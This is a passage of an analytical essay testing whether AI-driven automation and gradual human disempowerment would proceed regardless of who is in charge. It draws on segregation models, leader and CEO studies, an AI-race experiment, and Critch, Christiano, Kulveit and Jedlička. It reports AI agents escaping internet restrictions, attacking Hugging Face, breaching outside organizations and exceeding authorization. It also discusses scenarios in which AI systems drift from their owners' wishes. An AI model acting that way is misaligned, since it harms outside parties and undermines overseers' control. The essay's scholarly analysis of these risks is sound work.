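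One way to separate these causes is to test for an effect that only one of them would produce. If white residents leave once the share of nonwhite neighbours passes a tipping point, they should leave neighbourhoods near that point faster than neighbourhoods that are still almost all white. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, noted that this explanation was widely accepted and tested it on American census data from 1970 to 2000. He found more white flight from neighbourhoods that began with a high share of whites than from mixed ones. David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein (2008) found signs of tipping in most cities, at minority shares between 5 and 20 percent. These results conflict less than they seem to, because neighbourhoods that tip at such low shares are still mostly white.

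The choice of model also affects such tests, because a result that counts against one version of a model may not count against another. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, point out that nearly all empirical work assumes people care only about the mixture in their own neighbourhood. In Schelling's checkerboard model, they also react to people just across any boundary. Davis and colleagues compared the two versions using data for more than 100 American metropolitan areas.

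### Online groups and language models

*Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) applies the model to internet forums instead of neighborhoods. It simulates 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, spread over 20 communities. At each step, one person interacts with ten members of her community and leaves for another community at random if the share who agree with her is below a threshold. Communities became almost completely sorted by opinion once the threshold passed about 0.1, compared with about 0.3 in the spatial model. Despite the title, the simulated people do have a slight preference for agreement, since they leave when almost nobody agrees with them.

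Törnberg explains the low threshold by calculating that, in an evenly divided community, the chance that none of ten people agrees with you is about 0.1 percent, while the chance that at most one does is 1.1 percent. Raising the threshold past 0.1 therefore makes departures eleven times as likely, and each departure leaves the rest of the minority more isolated. But 100 people in 20 communities is an average of five each, so the ten interactions must include the same people several times. If each of four other members is as likely to agree as not, the chance that none agrees is one in sixteen. Much of the difference from Schelling may therefore come from the size of the groups, and Boke and colleagues' small neighbourhoods also tipped early. Running the model with larger communities would test this explanation.

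The model also suggests that filtering algorithms could keep communities mixed, because showing people more posts they agree with makes them less likely to leave. Törnberg doubts that the process would occur on networks such as X, where unfollowing an account doesn't change what other users see. He adds that a model can identify a possible mechanism without guaranteeing that it operates.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of about 320 agents in Schelling's segregation model with a language model. The ordinary agents compared colours directly, while the language model read sentences such as "Sky is beautiful" and decided whether each neighbour was similar. With or without the replacement, the share of contented agents rose from about 65 percent to nearly 100 percent within 60 steps, and statistical tests found no difference. This is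 a very mild substitution test, since the language model only counted similar neighbours and the old rule still decided whether the agent moved. The two smallest of the four language models failed preliminary checks, sometimes by getting stuck, so the process can be called agent-agnostic only with respect to agents that can do the task.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) compares the choices of different language models in one variant of its experiment. All the agents in each run were alike, so the experiment can't show what a mixed population would do. It also had no human participants. Running it with humans, as the paper proposes, would show which model's choices are closest to people's.

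### A test for the Production Web

Critch claims that automation would spread in much the same way whichever industry began it. A simulation could test this because it is a claim about what makes outcomes vary. The simulation could have 100 companies that trade with one another and with households for 60 quarters. Each quarter, every company's manager would look at the company's orders, costs and rivals and decide whether to hand more decisions to software. The outcome would be the share of output that companies produce without any human decision.

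The researcher would begin by fixing one set of market rules, including legal requirements, how quickly customers switch to a cheaper seller, and when banks stop lending to a company that loses money. She would then simulate the economy with management automating first and with engineering automating first, as in Critch's versions 1a and 1b. She would also compare managers who care only about profit with managers who accept lower profit to keep their staff. Chance affects who trades with whom, so each combination needs perhaps 20 runs.

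She would then repeat everything under different rules, such as a law requiring a person to approve major decisions in every company. If the rules stayed the same throughout, they couldn't explain any of the variation. List and Spiekermann's definition also requires that the effect disappear without its cause, so a third set of rules should remove the rivalry between companies. The invented results below cover the first two sets.

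| Automates first | Managers put first | Automated output, open competition | Automated output, human approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Profit | 90% | 40% |
| Engineering | Profit | 86% | 36% |
| Management | Staff | 74% | 24% |
| Engineering | Staff | 70% | 20% |

Changing the rules moves the average by 50 points, compared with 16 for the managers' values and 4 for the first sector. In a balanced table like this one, each factor's contribution to the variance is the square of half its effect, so the contributions are 625, 64 and 4. The rules account for 625 out of 693, or 90 percent.

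This percentage depends on which managers she includes. If she added some who would rather lose most of their business than automate, the gap between the two kinds of manager might grow from 16 points to 36. The rules would still move the average by 50 points, but their share of the variance would fall to 66 percent. She would therefore need evidence about how much real managers differ, and should report the gaps in points alongside the percentages.

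Averages can also hide how individual runs ended. Boke and colleagues found that close to the threshold, runs with identical settings sometimes ended segregated and sometimes nearly unchanged. If half the simulated economies automated completely and half hardly at all, the average of about 50 percent would describe none of them, and chance events early in a run would matter a great deal. The modeler should therefore publish the result of every run.

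To test whether automation is also robust, she could make a tenth of the automated companies bring back human managers halfway through the simulation and see whether automation returned to its former level. She could use the software that Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eco3S*, which can save a simulated economy at a chosen moment and restart it with a changed policy or changed instructions to the agents, so that the original and changed versions share the same history up to that point.

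But Eco3S also has an automated mode, which revises a simulation until its trends look plausible or it reaches a limit, typically ten rounds. A researcher who expects automation to spread could use this mode to keep revising the simulation until automation spreads in every economy. She should therefore choose her settings and the range of managers before seeing any results. Another team should also write the program again from her description, since others found the errors in Bruch and Mare's simulation only when they rebuilt it.

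Running time is a reason to begin with managers who follow simple formulas. In Blando and colleagues' experiment, a single language-model agent added about seven and a half minutes to each run of 60 steps. At that rate, 100 language-model managers would add about twelve weeks to the 160 runs behind the table if the calls ran one after another. She could then switch a few managers to language models and check whether the results changed.

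If the rules explained 90 percent of the variance, automation would be largely agent-agnostic in the simulated economy, but this would not show that a real economy follows the same rules. The result would depend heavily on how fast customers abandon a slower company, and automated customers may behave differently from today's. The simulation also would not test whether people would survive, since it measures only who makes the decisions.

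Fixing the rules also removes one of the main ways people affect an economy. Mill workers and the fishers of Alanya changed their situation by changing the rules, which the simulated managers cannot do. The researcher could let the managers lobby or vote, but the rules would then depend partly on the managers' values, and she could no longer divide the variance neatly between rules and values.

A low percentage might be more informative. If the outcome depended mostly on the managers even in an economy built on Critch's own assumptions about competition, competition alone would not make automation agent-agnostic. Critch would have to find another control loop or give up the claim that it hardly matters who the managers are.

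## How much difference the people in charge make

Outside a simulation, the death of a national leader in office is one of the closest things to a substitution test, because a heart attack or plane crash replaces the leader at a time that has little to do with how the country is doing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used such deaths to test whether economic growth depends on who governs.

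### National leaders who died in office

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a bad economy might have prompted the killing, and kept those who died of natural causes or in accidents. For 57 of these, they could compare average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after.

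Growth changed sharply after some leaders died. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 percent. But growth in the countries Jones and Olken studied had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year. The difference between two five-year averages then has a variance of 6²/5 + 6²/5, or 14.4, and a standard deviation of 3.8, so changes of nearly four points are common even when no leader has died.

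The variance of these changes around the 57 deaths was 31 percent higher than chance would produce, or about 4.5 above the expected 14.4. If a leader and his successor are unrelated draws from the same pool, each contributes half of the extra variance, about 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5 points. So a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points a year to growth, which would make an economy roughly 15 percent larger after ten years. Growth was as likely to get worse after a death as better. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, so the effect doesn't seem to come from these countries being unstable.

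The effect came from autocracies, where the same calculation gives 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest where no legislature or political party restrained the leader. They conclude that Weber came closest to the truth, since individuals matter where institutions are weak. The poorest countries were an exception, possibly because their states were too weak for any leader to accomplish much.

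Leaders in democracies may still matter despite this result. The test can detect an effect only if the successor differs from the person who died, and a governing party will usually choose someone similar. This is a realistic comparison for a substitution test, but it doesn't show what an outsider would have done. The democratic sample is also small, so the test could miss a modest effect.

The study also does not show which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. The figures above make this unsurprising, because an effect of 1.5 points is hard to see in a single case when chance alone often produces changes of nearly four.

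### Executives who change firms

Competition restrains managers in ways it doesn't restrain presidents, so managers might matter less. To separate executives' influence from that of their firms, *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top executives who each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If a firm starts buying other companies soon after an executive arrives, and her previous firm did the same, the purchases seem to reflect her influence.

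Bertrand and Schoar found that adding executives' identities to a model that already included the firm, the year and the firm's finances explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in firms' policies. For acquisitions, the gain was about 11 points. The average firm made 0.7 acquisitions a year. An executive at the 25th percentile for effect on acquisitions lowered this by 0.49, while one at the 75th percentile raised it by 0.44. When Bertrand and Schoar reran their analysis as if executives had joined their new firms three years earlier than they did, the link between policies at the executives' old and new firms almost disappeared.

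They say they aren't estimating a causal effect, because boards don't choose executives at random. A board that wants to expand will look for someone known for acquisitions, and if she turns the job down, it will probably find someone similar. Her style may be real, but the firm would probably have expanded without her.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) came closer to a substitution test. A summary of an earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011), gives the sample as 8,615 firms. The paper found that policies changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unconnected with their firm's situation. After other departures, policies changed more than usual, and the change was larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. These results suggest that boards change direction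 when they want to and appoint an executive to match. As in the democracies, though, a board that loses a chief executive unexpectedly may look for someone similar.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and generally found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned executives' periods of employment in the data, the effects were generally just as strong.

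Fitza had raised a similar problem with studies of profits. These studies estimate how much of the variation in firms' profits is associated with who the chief executive is, after accounting for year, industry and firm. In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Fitza got 17.7 percent with real data. He then replaced every firm's return on assets with a random number and still got 13.3 percent. An executive who serves only a few years will have a lucky or unlucky average, and the method counts that luck as the executive's effect.

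Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that Fitza had misread his results. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, observed over 20,348 company-years. Each chief executive after a firm's first adds a number that the calculation can adjust to fit the data. There are 2,228 of these executives, so they should "explain" about 2,228/20,348, or 10.9 percent, of the variation in pure noise. Quigley and Graffin got 11.0 percent with random data. A measure that corrects for this, and a method designed for data in which executives are grouped within firms, each reduce the effect in random data to almost nothing.

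| Share of variation in profits attributed to chief executives | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, corrected for the number of executives | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, method for grouped data | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin are right that Fitza's subtraction was too crude. But Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. This is plausible, because luck can last for years. If a fashion doubles demand for a firm's product for four years, a statistical correction for one-year luck will still leave the chief executive of those years with the credit.

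Executives were not replaced at random in any of these studies of profits, so I would give more weight to the study by Fee and colleagues, which comes closest to that. The large productivity gaps between plants in the same industry show that competition leaves firms room to differ, but a good location or an old routine could explain those gaps as easily as the boss could. As with national leaders, the effect of chief executives seems to depend on the setting, since Quigley et al. (2021) cite evidence that it varies between countries.

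### Safe and unsafe choices in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied competition over a dangerous technology directly. They recruited people online and paired them to act as companies racing each other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more per round. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

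Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

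The payoffs imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in all nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | You unsafe, rival safe | You safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 percent, the best choice is to do what the rival does. At 90 percent, safe development is the better choice unless the rival is almost certain to be unsafe.

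Real players didn't follow this arithmetic closely. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in a preregistered plan that people would choose safe development more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict unsafe choices, but the attitudes didn't. Players seem to have been somewhat less cautious in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later.

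The main findings therefore come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players responded to their rivals. For a player who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. In the researchers' preregistered regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

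The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Five regressions, including the registered one, included players' positions in the race, and only one showed a significant increase in unsafe choices when players were further behind (p = 0.048). That result applies only to rounds after both players had chosen safe development. For a player who had just chosen unsafe development, the same estimates imply that being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking.

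People's attitudes to risk made no detectable difference, which counts in favour of an agent-agnostic race. But players who began with unsafe development were somewhat more likely to choose it later, and the regressions left most of the variation unexplained. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that rivalry caused the unsafe choices. Testing this would require a version in which people develop the technology alone, for the same pay and at the same risk. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real developer whose system harms other people has less to lose, and so less reason to be careful.

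### AI developers in 2026

If the race between AI developers is agent-agnostic in Critch's sense, we should expect a company that holds back to either abandon its restraint or fall behind, and its rivals to do what it declined to do. If it matters who is in charge, we should expect companies under similar pressure to behave differently, and some to keep up their restraint even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

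Events in early 2026 favoured the first view. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually cautious, so its retreat is better evidence of competitive pressure than a less cautious company's would have been.

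People inside the industry then asked for a collective slowdown. In July more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would match this, but neither he nor Amodei promised to slow down alone.

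OpenAI nonetheless stopped some of its work. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

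OpenAI would not have given up a release if competition alone determined what it did. But each of these decisions followed a failure in its own systems, and continuing would have risked another attack, lawsuits and new regulation, so the pauses could also have been a response to pressure other than competition. After Anthropic's models breached outside organizations during tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Two companies with different leaders responded to accidents in much the same way, which suggests that accidents may work as a control loop that opposes competition. These cases provide little evidence about whether either company would slow down before an accident.

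The rivals' response would be the best test of robustness, but by early October 2026 it was too soon to judge. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted initial access. It must have been preparing the model well before OpenAI's pause, so the announcement isn't evidence that Google moved to fill a gap. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. To find out whether rivals filled the gap, researchers would need to compare the rivals' release dates and training runs with their plans from before September, and check whether OpenAI's customers left during the pause. A pause of a few weeks may also be too small a sacrifice to show whether a company would keep to a year-long one.

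### Who is responsible for a race

Some people object to describing AI development as a race that nobody controls. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and can raise the risk of conflict.

Under the experiment's payoffs, when the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe development should play safe only if she thinks her rival is at least 68 percent likely to do so. Telling her that everybody is racing could push her below that level, and if it does the same to her rival, both will earn 27 instead of 59. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, such talk makes no difference, because unsafe development earns more whatever her rival does. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is therefore strongest where developers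 would hold back if they trusted one another, and Altman's quick agreement with Amodei suggests that at least some of them might.

The other part of the objection is moral. If any company in the same position would have done the same, executives can say that the race made them do it. An executive who says this may be right that stopping alone would change little, but she can still support a rule that also binds her rivals. The owners of the Staffordshire potteries did this in 1863, when they asked Parliament for a law because no agreement among themselves would hold. Pressure that all companies face is a reason to have rules for all of them, and a company that lobbies against such rules can't excuse itself by blaming the competition.

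Experts on AI risk also see competition as a serious danger while holding particular actors responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The panel placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe. It estimated a 16.6 percent chance that they would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organizations and governments carried on as they were. Yet across the 24 risks, it assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A substitution test applies only to the third, so a developer whose own pause would change nothing because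 others would carry on can still be responsible in the other two ways.

The panel also thought that rules and other practical measures would help. With such measures in place, it still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was no longer one of them. Nobody can check these opinions against past races of this kind, but they suggest that the experts think people can change the competition between developers.

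## What changes when AI systems fill the roles

Jones and Olken compared one human leader with another, as did the studies of chief executives. An outcome that stays the same when one person replaces another might still change when software takes over the role. Software doing a manager's job draws no wage and buys nothing for itself, and its owner can copy or retrain it at will. Most social theorists could assume that whoever filled a role would be a person with a living to earn and a life outside the job. Sociologists have begun to take up the question of AI systems in these roles, and *A sociology without humans* (2026) calls for reflection on their spread and the investment in giving them more agency.

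### Why societies have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society through this substitution, without any AI system seizing power. They see two reasons why economies, cultures and states give people as much of what they want as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that none of them could run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

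Companies need people as workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend as consumers. Labour has received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. If AI systems can do that too, companies will pay for computing instead of wages, households will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what households want.

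Wages might fall without much warning. In a simplified projection based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Automation can also come sooner because people expect it. If students think software will soon translate as well as they could, fewer will train as translators, and employers will then have to rely on the software.

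In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues use Boyd and Richerson's idea that beliefs and practices compete to be copied. Until now they could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community failed. This protection was never complete, but it limited how much harm a belief could do and still survive. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread however much it harmed the people who held it.

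States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated recruits had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse his orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a source such as oil and has less need to respond to its citizens.

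Suppose people pay £80 of every £100 a government collects. Closing half the schools would save £6 but would eventually cut the taxes people can pay by a tenth, or £8. A government that cared only about revenue would keep the schools open. Now suppose AI companies pay £90 and people pay £10. Closing the schools would still save £6 but lose only £1 in taxes, so the same government would close them because its income comes from a different source.

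People could try to use one system to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden, because people would then depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the government that is supposed to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. So when people lose influence in one system, they tend to lose it in the others too, much as Luhmann's coupled systems irritate one another. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

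The comparison with oil states supports only part of this. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government still answers to voters. Pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor serve in the army, and governments spend heavily on them because they vote. So political rights can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which may have helped create those rights. But Norwegians still staff their own courts, army and ministries, and pensioners rely on younger workers who expect to retire one day. AI could take over those jobs too, so neither example shows how well rights would hold up if the state no longer needed its citizens.

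### Would aligned systems prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Christiano had disputed a similar claim in 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He asked Critch when exactly a company in the Production Web starts using its resources against its own shareholders. He argued that if the company's software works for the shareholders and they are running out of food, it should put as much effort into securing food as into building factories, and that if it could see the disaster coming, it could also tell the board.

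Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control. The automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to stop holding them. The software warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. In this version, the boards lose control because bargaining between competitors fails, even though the software follows its instructions.

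Christiano thought this was a central example of the misalignment researchers are trying to prevent. A system isn't working for its owners if it keeps them happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want, or if it returns their property only when they check on it every day.

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. If a system makes the right decision 99.99 percent of the time, the chance that it gets a million decisions right is 0.9999 to the power of a million, which is practically zero.

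But the calculation assumes that nobody corrects any faults. If the board reviews the system after every thousand decisions and repairs any faults, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong since the last review, compared with 37 percent if it waits for ten thousand decisions. The arithmetic therefore supports Critch's worry about boards that give up their meetings more than it supports a general claim that small faults must add up to disaster.

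Christiano accepted that alignment has degrees, but said that the companies in Critch's story were not even roughly serving their shareholders. Another commenter suggested that they might be imagining different kinds of review. If a small team can review the system in a couple of days, a board that skips reviews has an only slightly misaligned system to begin with. If a review takes a large share of the effort spent training the system, the board may never have had much control over it.

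Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that governments would step in. He pointed out that a few powers produce much of the world's output and control even more of its AI and computing industries. He put yearly output at over $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan, over $14 trillion for China, and over $130 trillion for the world. The world total is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, but the other figures aren't. At market exchange rates the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, so these powers produced more than 60 percent of it, which makes his point stronger.

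These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders if extinction was coming, and there are few enough leaders that they could make a deal. Shulman added that this could change if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the great powers. He also thought that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though they probably wouldn't.

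One reader replied with a version of Flash War in which the military systems are loyal but bad at judging threats. They persuade their leaders to promise automatic retaliation, and the leaders agree because the systems have done well in other fields. Shulman thought that a system powerful enough to be given that role should be able to forecast the danger. That seems too confident, since a system can be excellent at logistics and still misjudge how an enemy will react to a threat, and nobody can get much experience of nuclear crises.

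Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures will give up control of their technology step by step until humanity dies out this century. He explained how this could happen without alarming the governments in Shulman's argument. Part of one culture starts to put efficient business ahead of everything else, too gradually to prompt a crisis meeting, and the country grows more powerful. Its rival allows the same change to keep up. Critch also thought that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could.

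Christiano asked why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Critch's best answer was that companies find it easier to bargain over simple goals, such as more output, than complicated ones, such as protecting human values. This is plausible, because a contract can specify a price or a quantity much more easily than a good life. But it explains only why such agreements would be easier to write, not why the firms' owners, who could see their own prospects getting worse, would not tell their loyal software to stop.

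Under the substitution test, Christiano and Shulman expect the Production Web to end differently if honest systems that serve their owners replace all the AI systems in the story. Critch thinks that replacing one company's system would change little. These claims are compatible because the process could continue whichever firm reforms and still depend on most firms having systems that drift. Aligning each system is one way to change them all, so Christiano is right that Critch's story needs a good deal of ordinary misalignment. The weakness of Shulman's remedy is that it depends on leaders recognizing the danger and believing their advisers. The AI developers that paused work in 2026 did so after accidents that everyone could see, and Critch's boards never have such an accident.

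The argument is also more reassuring for owners than for anyone else. A perfectly loyal system makes its owner richer, but it does nothing for someone who owns no shares and has lost her job. She would have to rely on tax-funded public support, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why a state that no longer needed her would keep paying for it.

### Resistance and its limits

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that writers on gradual disempowerment portray the public as far too passive. His main examples are the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He calls both scenarios technologically deterministic, because in them technology develops more or less by its own logic and people only react. He prefers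 the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

Jedlička describes how people's interpretations of AI could lead to conflict. People who lose their jobs may blame AI even if bad management was the cause, and that belief will affect how they vote and which groups they join. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" whom it has pushed aside. People who grow attached to responsive AI companions could join the loyalists, while others may resist a system that seems to limit their freedom. He also doubts that disempowerment would be as "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues expect, because countries differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies.

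His claim that they include only feedback that makes things worse is not quite fair, because they discuss strikes, elections, disobedient soldiers and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken each. The criticism better fits Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026). In Sahoo's model, governments attend to whatever causes outrage, lose the staff who could plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI with fixed values, and each step strengthens the others. Sahoo reports that common safeguards delay the loss of human control but don't prevent it. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the model resists more strongly as people lose more control.

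Jedlička cites two revolts as evidence that people push back: the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. After the Luddite attacks, Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime, the government sent thousands of troops, and the industry went on mechanizing. The Luddites show that technological change can provoke organized resistance, which is all Jedlička strictly claims, but not that resistance changes the course of the technology. The government that defeated them still needed human soldiers, and a government with automated police would presumably have found it easier.

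The Swing rioters did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the best-known history of the riots, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, partly, it seems, because labour was so cheap that the machines had saved many farmers little money. In 2023, American screenwriters stayed on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, when the studios couldn't do without them. Resistance seems to work best when the other side loses little by giving way or still needs the people resisting. Jedlička notes that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than weavers were. But their skills help them bargain only until the software can replace them, so they would have to act early.

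A small invented model shows how much depends on timing. In it, competition adds 3 percentage points a year to the share of important decisions that AI systems make, and opposition removes 16 × a × (1 − a) points a year, where a is that share as a fraction. Opposition is weak when people have lost too little to be angry, and also when they have lost too much to be able to resist.

| AI systems' share of decisions | Added by competition | Removed by opposition | Change in the year |
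|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.4 | +1.6 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.4 | +1.6 |

If AI systems start out making 10 percent of decisions, their share rises towards 25 percent and stays there. If it rises slightly above 25 percent, opposition grows and brings it back. This is a control loop that protects people, as Jedlička would expect. But if a war or a sudden improvement in AI pushes the share past 75 percent, people no longer have enough control to reverse it, and it keeps rising until AI systems make every decision, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The same happens from any starting point if competition adds more than 4 points a year, because opposition can never remove more than that.

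So the two sides could be describing the same process under different conditions. To find out which conditions hold, researchers would need to know how fast people are delegating decisions and how quickly they lose the power to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision, which would help with the first question. Strikes and elections over AI would provide some evidence on the second.

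Jedlička's most original idea is that the forecast itself could provoke the resistance. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI causes reactions strong enough to change how AI develops. A warning could then prevent what it predicts. But he also says that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden upheaval. These caveats are reasonable, but they leave his account compatible with almost any future. He admits that it is not a complete predictive model and doesn't yet specify when each mechanism would prevail.

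### Copying and selection

The older theories describe how people behave in roles, so each has to be checked before we apply it to AI systems. The theory of selection may suit AI systems better than it suited people. Selection needs methods that last, as Winter pointed out, and software preserves them better than staff do. A baker who opens a second shop has to train new staff, and they learn her methods imperfectly. A company whose methods are software can copy them exactly to a hundred branches. With exact copies, the transmission term in the Price equation is zero, and only selection changes the average.

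But copying also leaves less variety for selection to act on. A company that can retrain its whole workforce in a week may adapt where Hannan and Freeman would have expected it to close. An industry could then change much faster than we would expect from its bankruptcies.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of cultural copying between machines. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Their posted conversations and the newspaper coverage became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through published text. It is weak evidence that such patterns can now spread without people, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and companies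 now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing.

### Obedient officials

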